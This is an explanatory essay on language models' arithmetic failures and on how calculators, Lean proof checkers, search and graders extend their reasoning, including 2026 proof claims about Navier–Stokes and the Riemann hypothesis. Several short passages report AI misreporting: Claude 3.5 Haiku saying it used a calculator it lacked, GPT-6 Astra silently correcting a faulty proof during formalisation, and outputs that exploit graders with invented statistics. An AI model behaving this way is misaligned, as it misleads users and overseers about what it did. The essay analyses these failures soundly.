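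The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that models have particular trouble with the middle digits of a product. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the leading digits depend mostly on the numbers' rough size. The middle digits depend on nearly all the digits of both numbers and on all the carries.

Language models make mistakes even in addition if the numbers are long enough. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on adding pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and giving just the answer. Without a code tool, every model's accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, and most models made some mistakes at 20 digits. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's.

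One error is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as though one had shifted a few places. This seems to come partly from how models read digits. GPT-5 receives a long number in groups of three digits counted from the left, with any leftover digits at the end. It was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

The other is the close carry. A column that adds up to 9 carries nothing, while one that adds up to 10 carries a one, so a small internal error can make the model add a carry or miss one. Bie and colleagues found that these errors are roughly independent. If the chance of error at each close carry is *p*, the chance of getting all *n* of them right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In random numbers, about 19 columns in every 100 add up to 9 or 10, so a model that errs at only 2 per cent of them would get a 100-digit sum right about 68 per cent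 of the time.

### Letting a program do the sum

The usual remedy is a tool call, so that the model doesn't do the calculation at all. Suppose that somebody asks it this: *A bottling plant fills 4,817 crates with 396 bottles each. It finds 1,258 cracked bottles and throws them away. It packs the rest in boxes of 24. How many boxes can it fill, and how many bottles are left over?*

The model reads the question and, instead of an answer, produces a short program in the programming language Python:

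```python
sound = 4817 * 396 - 1258
print(sound // 24, sound % 24)
```

The first line multiplies the crates by the bottles in each and subtracts the cracked ones. In the second line, the double slash divides and drops the fraction, and the percent sign gives the remainder. The harness passes the program to an interpreter, which calculates that there are 1,906,274 sound bottles and returns "79428 2". The model reads this and then writes that the plant can fill 79,428 boxes, with two bottles left over.

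The model had to recognise that cracked bottles call for subtraction and that "left over" means a remainder, but it didn't have to multiply anything. Hofstadter's barrier remains, because the model has no more access to the circuits it runs on than before. It sent a written request and read the reply, much as a person uses a pocket calculator.

*PAL: Program-aided Language Models* (Gao et al., 2022) introduced a method in which a language model writes a program and an interpreter runs it. Gao and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Codex solved 65.6 per cent of the problems when it reasoned in ordinary sentences and did its own arithmetic, and 72.0 per cent when it wrote programs for the interpreter to run. When the researchers replaced the numbers in the problems with much larger ones, accuracy fell to 20.1 per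 cent with written reasoning but only to 61.2 per cent with programs.

The stories in the problems hadn't changed, so most of the collapse in the first case must have come from arithmetic. The score with programs also fell, by about eleven points, although an interpreter handles seven digits as easily as two. Perhaps the unusual numbers made some stories harder to interpret. Even with the original numbers, the method missed 28 per cent of the problems, and faulty arithmetic can't explain those misses. Later models solve nearly all of GSM8K, but the comparison still clearly separates the errors a calculator fixes from the rest.

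### Why tools enlarge what a model can solve

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, set out to prove that a calculator does more than make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve given luck or enough time.

Their proof concerns a model's *support*, the set of all texts that it has a nonzero probability of producing in reply to a question. Because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, they mainly use the stricter *empirical support*, which includes only texts whose probability is at least some threshold ε. They compare the same model with and without a tool.

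A model with a tool can produce everything the same model can produce without it, because it can always ignore the tool. To show that it can also produce more, Lin and Xu imagine a problem whose answer comes from a *random oracle*, a black box that returns a random string of *m* binary digits for each new input and the same string if the input is repeated. The model with the tool can query the box, while the model without it has to guess and is right with probability 2<sup>−*m*</sup>. If *m* is 256, as in a widely used family of codes for checking files, that probability is about one in 10<sup>77</sup>. Under any sensible probability threshold for what a model can produce, only the model with the tool can produce the correct solution.

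This proves less about calculation than it may seem to, because the box contains information that the model lacks, and the same proof would work if the box were a telephone directory. Ordinary arithmetic, by contrast, uses public rules that a model could in principle follow in writing.

Lin and Xu's other argument, which covers that case, is that a model can read and write only a limited number of tokens on one problem, and a written calculation uses up tokens at every step. Checking ten million numbers one by one in writing would take at least ten million short passages, but a program with a loop can check any number of them in a few dozen tokens. Solving 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns takes one line of code that calls a standard library, while the school method would require writing out hundreds of millions of multiplications. So for any token limit, there are problems too large to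 work out in writing that a program within the limit can still solve.

This is a much better reason to think that the combination adds something new, and it also applies to people with pencil and paper. But the theorem counts only tokens, and a program also needs time to run. A three-line program can specify a search through 10<sup>30</sup> possible proofs, but no computer will finish that search. The theorem also assumes that the model can write the right program, and it doesn't establish how often the model will.

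Lin and Xu tested a language model on mathematics competition problems, with and without a Python interpreter. They measured the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. If the interpreter only prevented slips, the model without it should catch up when given enough attempts, but the model with it kept a clear lead. The interpreter also helped on problems that need an abstract insight and little calculation. The model sometimes used the insight to turn the problem into something a program could compute, and sometimes used code to explore possibilities and check guesses.

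That is evidence for the complementarity that the argument's fourth premise depends on. A mathematician who can test a conjecture on a million cases in a second will try conjectures that would otherwise not be worth testing. But competition problems have exact answers and state all the relevant facts, so a calculator helps with them about as much as it can with any problem.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

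Much of a public argument in 2025 was about whether a test of reasoning should allow tools. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used puzzles to test models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

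The models did well on small versions but failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens to spare. Even when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method into the question, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning has basic limits and doesn't amount to a general ability to follow a procedure.

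In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply that listed the model Claude Opus as co-author, Alex Lawsen objected to the scoring. With 15 discs, a full solution has 32,767 moves, which is too long for the models to write out. In some answers, the models wrote that they were stopping to save space. Some larger versions of another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution, and the test had marked models as failing them. Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that prints the 15-disc solution, and they produced correct programs in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

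The objection about the river puzzle is right. The objection about length is weaker, because the models were already failing at ten discs, where the solution has 1,023 moves. At ten tokens a move, that takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000. The failures more likely come from errors over many steps, as in the addition of long numbers, and perhaps also from a learned tendency to avoid writing out a thousand moves.

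The Tower of Hanoi program shows that a model which can't reliably carry out a thousand steps itself can still state the rule that generates them, and an interpreter will then follow the rule without error. Zhao Song and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave reasoning models a Python interpreter and a place to store intermediate results, and reported better performance on the Apple puzzles. However, the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model may have seen the program many times in training. Producing it is therefore weak evidence that the model could work out the procedure for an unfamiliar puzzle.

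Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, welcomed Apple's results. He conceded that many people would also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. But he had always taken general AI to mean a machine that combines human strengths with those of computers, and he had no interest in one that couldn't do arithmetic. By that standard, it is fair to let the model use an interpreter, since the interpreter is part of the combined system, and to count the model's failure to use it as a failure of that system.

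### Scores with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from specialists in many subjects. About two fifths are mathematical. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, answered about 40 per cent correctly without tools and 53 per cent with them. Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, scored about 57 per cent without tools and 65 per cent with them.

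Tools therefore added 13 points for one model and 8 for the other. Not all of this came from calculation, because the models could also search the web, which helps with questions such as one about a rare manuscript. These gains are an upper limit on what exact arithmetic contributed, and the true contribution may be much smaller.

The newer model without tools also did slightly better than the older one with them, so improving the model raised the score on this exam more than giving the older model tools did. Most of the questions that Opus 4.6 missed even with an interpreter must have depended on something else, such as knowing an obscure fact or seeing how to begin.

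### Where the connection fails

The interpreter does its part almost perfectly, so most remaining errors come from the text passed between it and the model. Bie and colleagues tested long additions on several models, including a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It did far better than the others but still made mistakes. Sometimes it attempted the sum without the tool, and sometimes it ran the program but miscopied the correct total into its answer. A harness could prevent much of this by requiring a tool call for every sum above a certain length and inserting the result directly into the answer.

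It is harder to guard against the model choosing the wrong calculation. If the question about the bottling plant had asked how many boxes the plant *needs*, the answer would be 79,429, because the last two bottles need a box as well. The program shown above would still return 79,428. Exact arithmetic doesn't prevent this error, because the interpreter only runs the program the model wrote and has no access to the original question. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that scores on word problems combine understanding the language, planning the solution and doing the arithmetic, so it is difficult to tell from a wrong final answer which of these failed.

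The program itself may also contain a subtle error. In Python, a single slash between two whole numbers gives a rounded result. If a model uses it to divide 200,000,000,000,000,002 by 2, the interpreter returns 10<sup>17</sup> and loses the final 1, whereas the double slash gives the exact answer. A model that does not check the result will pass the error on. Failed calls can also harm later steps, because the faulty program and its output stay in the text that the model reads next. *PruneTIR* (2026) describes a method that removes such calls while the model is working, which reduces their effect on the rest of the solution.

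A model can use its own rough arithmetic to check a program's output. Bolton and colleagues found that small models with no tools usually get the size of a product nearly right, so a capable model could notice if a program returned 79 boxes or 79 million instead of 79,429. It probably wouldn't notice 79,428. People check calculators in much the same way and miss the same errors.

Finally, a model may describe a calculation that never took place. In the Transformer Circuits Thread article that traced 36 plus 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku was also asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the article concludes that it was probably just guessing. A user who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model called a tool. The harness's record shows whether it did, because ordinary software, rather than the model, writes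 the record each time a program runs.

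## How proof checkers and search extend a model's reasoning

Besides calling a calculator, a model can work in a loop with a verifier such as the proof assistant Lean. The model proposes an answer, the verifier accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection the model tries again, often with an error message. Developers can also train the model on the answers that passed, which makes it more likely to produce similar ones. The loop works best in mathematics, which supplies most of the evidence that a model combined with exact logic can perform a task much better than either could alone.

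### What repeated attempts are worth

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *q*, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *q* is 1 per cent, 500 attempts include a correct answer about 99 per cent of the time. A perfect verifier can pick out that answer, which raises the success rate from 1 per cent to about 99 per cent but takes up to 500 times as much computation.

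That cost is falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold a year, which they consider conservative. At that rate, the same money would buy about 1,000 times as many attempts after five years. Training on accepted answers could also reduce the number of attempts needed. If it raises *q* from 1 to 5 per cent, a 99 per cent chance of success takes about 90 attempts instead of about 460.

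However, *q* describes a single problem. A model with an average success rate of 1 per cent over a hundred problems may solve one of them every time and the other 99 never, in which case further attempts won't solve any more of them.

The verifier's accuracy matters just as much as *q*, the share of the model's attempts that are correct. Suppose the verifier passes every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If *q* is 1 per cent, 10,000 attempts contain 100 correct answers and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 495 pass. Only 100 of the 595 accepted answers, about 17 per cent, are right. More attempts don't improve this share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. In general, if the verifier passes every correct answer and a fraction *f* of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is *q*/(*q* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

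| Wrong answers that pass | Accepted answers that are right, if *q* = 1% | Accepted answers that are right, if *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 83% |
| 1% | 50% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 99.96% |

A mediocre verifier is good enough for problems the model often gets right anyway, but the verifier must be almost perfect at the edge of the model's ability, where a superhuman result would have to come from. Scientists face a similar problem because the usual test of statistical significance passes about one in twenty treatments that do nothing. Smith warns in an Asia Times essay that unscrupulous researchers can use AI models to search data until a spurious result passes.

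A verifier that could judge unfinished answers would help even more. If a proof has 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a billion tries. If the verifier confirmed each right step immediately, the model would need only about 60 tries at individual steps to finish the proof. Lean partly does this by confirming that a step is valid, but a valid step may not help finish the proof, so the model still has to judge which directions are promising.

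### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Google DeepMind built two systems that divide the work in different ways. AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. It combines a language model with a *symbolic engine*, a conventional program that starts from the facts in the problem and applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until nothing new follows.

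The engine can only use points and lines that are already in the diagram, and many olympiad problems need an extra one. Suppose the task is to prove that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal in a triangle *ABC* whose sides *AB* and *AC* are equal. If the engine finds no proof, the model suggests adding *D*, the midpoint of *BC*. The triangles *ABD* and *ACD* now have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. In harder problems, the model and the engine alternate many times, and the system explores several hundred suggestions in parallel.

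Few human proofs exist in a form such a model could learn from, so the researchers generated their own. They drew random diagrams, let the engine deduce everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the points it depended on. When a proof needed a point that the theorem didn't mention, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, some nine million of which involved an added point or line.

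On 30 olympiad geometry problems, AlphaGeometry solved 25 within the competition's time limits, while an average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. Its deduction engine solved 14 alone and 18 with hand-written rules for adding points. The language model therefore contributed a great deal, but it was small and had learned only geometry. AlphaGeometry had nothing like human-level general reasoning, so its result is better evidence for narrow superiority than for the argument about combined systems.

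AlphaProof covers a much wider range of mathematics because it works in Lean. According to Lean FRO, which develops Lean, DeepMind's *Nature* paper on the system came out in November 2025, more than a year after the competition result it describes. AlphaProof learns by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It earns a reward when Lean accepts its proof.

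A language model first translated a large collection of problems into Lean, producing millions of formal statements to practise on. Even a bad translation was useful, because it was still a definite statement that the system could try to prove or disprove. A neural network uses what remains to be proved to suggest next steps and estimate how far the proof is from complete. A search program follows the most promising branches, and Lean rejects every invalid step. The network then trains on each completed proof, so it gets better at choosing steps and the system can prove statements it previously could not. For the hardest problems, the system generates a large number of variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on those before returning to the original.

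At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas the contestants had nine hours. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangement. With a perfect verifier and a great deal of computing power, the systems matched but did not surpass very good school students.

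A measured score can take the place of a proof. In AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind presented in 2025, language models propose changes to a computer program, and an automatic test runs the program and scores it. The best programs are kept in a pool, and the models build on them in the next round. A score gives more guidance than Lean's pass-or-fail check because it shows which of two failed attempts came closer. Genewein and colleagues list faster methods of multiplying matrices and improvements to chip circuits among AlphaEvolve's results. One of these methods multiplies two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best general method known since 1969 needed 49.

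### From exam questions to open problems

FrontierMath is a set of difficult maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, most of which have definite answers that a program can check. QbitAI reported in September 2026, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest level, was about 5 per cent when Epoch introduced it in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch's corrections addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so the verifier was far from perfect even though specialists had written the problems for automatic checking.

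Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and nobody can check a proof against an answer sheet as they can an exam answer. Epoch AI therefore assembled 68 of Paul Erdős's open problems, each with a formal statement in Lean, so that a program can check any proposed proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them within a fixed budget. This success rate is low, but each solution is new mathematics because the problems were open. Epoch fixed the list in advance, so the result includes the 66 failures.

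Most announcements of solved problems leave out the failed attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. OpenAI said each cost less than $2,000, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can develop unlimited speed in a finite time, one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an unreleased model proved that it can, in the version of the problem where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A proof of this version would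 settle the official problem, but OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

About 10,000 copies of the model worked in parallel for 88 hours, exchanging messages and running code, before they found the proof. Together they produced about 130 billion tokens, which would have taken a single copy more than 80 years at 50 tokens a second. People also made important choices, such as assigning some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. After about 100 copies solved a related problem without viscosity, people moved more copies to Navier–Stokes. They also passed useful intermediate results between groups.

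GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, considers this step remarkable in itself, because writing machine-checkable proofs was extremely tedious until very recently. OpenAI says Lean checked the result after the model had found it. AlphaProof instead used Lean to reject bad steps throughout the search.

Lean also seems to have played little part in the search for the next set of results. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, in The Indian Express, relays a report that nearly all of them came from a single copy of the model answering a single prompt. An average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. These results weaken the case that exact logic is what lets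 these systems surpass people. Much of the improvement must come from better reasoning in ordinary mathematical language, although the model may have learned some of that reasoning by practising against verifiers during training.

The success rate is hard to work out. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Dividing the 372 groups by 4,000 gives about 9 per cent, but one group may answer several problems, and OpenAI may have solved others that it considered too minor to publish.

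### What mathematicians have confirmed

About 42 per cent of the main results in the October batch have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, and the first came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 more, some to repair proofs and others to correct claims or assumptions.

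Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but it counts only the errors found in the first day, and careful reading takes longer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

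Several prominent claims were still unchecked in late 2026. One was a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. On 26 October, OpenAI released two further proofs for experts to examine. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about rotating needles, to any number of dimensions. The other refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast algorithms can be, though Genewein and colleagues still call it a candidate refutation.

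Results with Lean proofs have fared better. The most famous concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Claude failed to prove it but produced a smaller related result, and Anthropic then had that result formalised. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the full hypothesis, about 17 million lines long, which he had developed with an internal version of Claude. A day later, Lean FRO and the group that maintains Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

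A proof checker can work mechanically through 17 million lines, which nobody could read in a year. The proof is also good evidence that a combined system can solve a mathematical problem that people had failed to solve for more than 160 years. But that system included Alpöge, who chose the general approach, building on a method that Sergei Stepanov had used for a simpler problem in 1969. Claude worked out crucial steps that went beyond Alpöge's expertise. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College called the proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built.

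Checking a proof also doesn't show what the theorem is useful for. In December, outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, found that one of OpenAI's proofs also settles a harder problem about the size of logical circuits. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports the discovery, citing New Scientist. Lean checks only the theorem it is given, so it took people who knew the field to notice the wider consequence.

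### When the formal statement isn't the intended one

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Lean can't confirm that the statement at the top of a file correctly expresses the famous problem. Small conventions can change the meaning. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that number system has no negatives, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A careless translation of a deep conjecture may therefore be true or false merely because of such a convention, and a system that makes thousands of attempts is likely to find that shortcut first.

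Two independent tools compared Alpöge's statement of the Riemann hypothesis with the one already in Mathlib, which people had written without his proof in mind. This is a strong safeguard, but many research problems have no such reference version. Of Epoch's 68 Erdős statements, 50 came from a Google project that collects formal conjectures, and an AI translated the other 18. Epoch's staff reviewed those 18 and found no faults, but they say that they aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain.

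Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem is harder when the original is open to interpretation. Yang–Mills theory underlies the physics of three of the four fundamental forces, and solving one of the Millennium Prize problems requires proving that the theory exists mathematically and has a property called a mass gap. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence half. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists examined the Lean code, which is about a million lines long, and declared on 10 November that it matched the problem. The committee didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

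The mathematical physicist Peter Woit disagrees. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes "weak existence" proofs unless they also establish further properties of the theory. He argues that OpenAI's proof is of this excluded kind. If he is right, the code may be free of errors and still not meet the prize problem's requirements. Edward Witten, who helped write that description, called the result a very important milestone, but he expects the mass gap to remain unsolved for a long time. A proof checker cannot settle a dispute like this, because the disagreement is about what counts as an answer.

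A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it supposedly checks. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the school exercise of showing that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup> and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only that the Lean version had passed might conclude that the faulty proof was sound.

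Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. At one point, OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of a function than appear in the result, but the Lean code needs five and proves its bound differently. At another point, both the bound and the argument for it differ. The researchers conclude that the Lean code establishes the theorem but gives no assurance that the paper's proof is correct, though they don't claim it is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

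Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can faithfully translate every possible text. People can still check a particular translation of a particular theorem, so the result doesn't undermine the certification of the Riemann proof. But it means part of the verification will probably keep depending on judgement about meaning, which comes from the reasoning half of the system.

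### Fields without a cheap verifier

Even within mathematics, verification is quick only after someone has formalised the proof. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an unreleased model on ten research problems that specialists had set as a challenge. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Outside mathematics and programming, checks are often even slower or don't exist.

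Strategic decisions can be verified by their outcomes, but this check is slow and unreliable and can rarely be used twice on the same problem. When a government decides whether to impose sanctions on a neighbour, the result may take ten years to appear, and by then an election, a drought and a new alliance have also affected it. Luck may make a bad policy succeed or a good one fail. Like a company negotiating with a supplier, the government can't try 500 options and keep the best.

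Ethics poses a different difficulty because the standard for judging an answer can itself be in dispute. A doctor may wonder whether to tell a frightened patient the whole truth. Ten years later, it may be clear how the patient fared, but people who agree on every consequence can still disagree about whether the doctor did right. More computing power doesn't obviously help settle a question like this.

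If superhuman performance came only through propose-and-verify, the argument's fourth premise would fail in these fields, because the combined system would remain about as good as its reasoner. Defenders of the argument can reply that simulations and graders could replace a verifier. A system might test its strategies in a simulated world and have a panel of other models grade its essays, plans and moral arguments.

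### Whether simulations and graders can stand in

Simulation has worked extremely well in board games. DeepMind's Go programs improved by playing millions of games against themselves. The rules of Go define the game completely, so the simulation is perfect, and the final position shows exactly who won. A simulated supplier in a negotiation, however, is only a guess about how suppliers behave, so a system that trains against it may get very good at exploiting errors in that guess.

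Meta's Cicero system played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Its developers reported in *Science* in 2022 that it had finished in the top 10 per cent of players with more than one game in an online league. They couldn't rely on self-play alone, because a system that learns only from copies of itself can develop habits that human players don't understand or trust, so they kept its play close to records of human games. Cicero was a success for simulation in a field that involves persuasion, but the human data limited how far it could depart from human play, and its performance was strong by human standards but not far beyond them.

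Even unreliable graders can help a lot. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, and a grader's score is the true quality plus a random error that varies just as much. If the model writes 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will on average be about 2.3 standard deviations better than the model's usual work, compared with 3.2 for a perfect grader. The noisy grader therefore provides most of the possible improvement, and nobody has to define exactly what makes an answer good.

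The calculation assumes that the grader's errors are random. Suppose instead that one answer in 200 contains something that earns a high score for a bad reason, such as an invented statistic. The chance that at least one such answer appears is about 5 per cent in 10 attempts, but more than 99 per cent in 1,000. When one appears, the grader picks it. Repeated attempts therefore raise the chance of getting a rare trick just as they raise the chance of getting a rare correct proof. Training on the grader's choices makes this worse, because the model learns to produce the trick more often.

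Several graders are better than one if they make different mistakes. If *q* is 1 per cent and a grader passes 5 per cent of wrong answers, 17 per cent of the answers it accepts are right. Adding a second, independent grader of the same quality raises that share to about 80 per cent, and a third raises it to about 99 per cent. But if the second grader passes half of the wrong answers that the first passed, the share rises only to about 29 per cent. Models trained on much the same text probably share many of their mistakes, so a panel of them is probably less reliable than the same number of independent graders.

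In practice, models have had mixed results as proof checkers. Smith's essay cites a case in which a model, acting as a hostile reviewer, found a serious flaw in a cryptography proof that human reviewers had passed. The mathematician Melissa Lee got a less useful result when she asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check one of the prominent claims in OpenAI's October batch. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), the model dismissed the claim as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That verdict doesn't show that the claim is false, because a weaker model may be unable to follow a stronger one's proof. In that case, its approval would mean little too.

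In the cryptography case, people could confirm the flaw once the model had found it. With a strategy for the next decade, they often couldn't tell a brilliant plan from a merely persuasive one until it was too late to matter. A grader can still filter out plans with contradictions, wrong figures or forgotten risks, and an adviser who never overlooked any of these would be better than most human advisers. The size of this advantage depends on how many plans fail for these reasons rather than because somebody misjudged an opponent.

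A panel can also grade moral arguments, but a system that scored far above everyone else would have shown only that it was extremely good at winning the panel's approval. The score would reflect better moral judgement only if the panel was right, and there is no verifier to check whether it was.

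## How much faster calculation can speed up a whole task

A calculation or a proof check is usually one step in a longer piece of work. If a bookkeeper spends one hour a day adding columns of figures and seven hours on everything else, even a machine that adds instantly can only shorten her eight-hour day to seven hours.

The general rule is *Amdahl's law*, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share. Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes on work a machine can accelerate, and *s* the factor by which that work gets faster. The whole task then speeds up by

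*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The unchanged work still takes 1 − *p* of the original time, and the accelerated work takes *p*/*s*. However large *s* becomes, *S* can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*). For the bookkeeper, that limit is 8/7, or about 1.14.

| Share of the task accelerated | That share runs 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 85% | 4.3 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
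| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Once part of a task is fast, making that part even faster adds very little, and larger gains come from speeding up more of the task. For faster calculation alone to make a whole task five times faster, calculation must have taken up at least 80 per cent of the original time. The share of the work that is multiplication therefore matters more than a computer's billionfold speed advantage at it.

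### Licklider's record of his working time

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) tried to find out how much intellectual work a machine could take over. He knew of no study that had timed the mental work of a scientist or engineer, so he timed his own in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. Because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, he spent several hours converting their results to a common form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

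With *p* at 0.85, even an infinitely fast assistant would have made Licklider only 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast.

Licklider's 85 per cent is a rough figure. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. The figure also covers more than arithmetic. A 1957 computer could have converted the noise measurements, but it couldn't have found the six experiments. If only half of the 85 per cent had been calculation, a perfect calculator would have made him about 1.7 times as fast. A language model with tools can also search the literature and draw the graphs, so the full 85 per cent is a more reasonable figure for it than for a 1957 computer.

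Licklider also noticed that his choice of problems depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on whether the clerical work was feasible. Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same, but the computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster machines tend to take on bigger tasks. If Licklider had gone on spending 85 per cent of his day on calculation and done it 1,000 times faster, he would have got through about 850 times as much work in a day. But nearly all of that work would be sums and graphs, and his insights wouldn't increase in proportion. Gustafson's way of counting suits a search like the protein experiments at Ginkgo, where every extra trial had some chance of being the best, but not a question that six measurements can settle.

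### When the reasoning runs faster too

Licklider's limit of 6.7 assumes that the other 15 per cent of the work, the thinking itself, goes on at human speed. In a combined system, a machine does that part as well. Amdahl's law extends easily to this case, because one can divide each part's share by its own speed-up and add the results. If calculation runs 1,000 times faster and reasoning 10 times faster, then

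*S* = 1 / (0.85/1,000 + 0.15/10) ≈ 63

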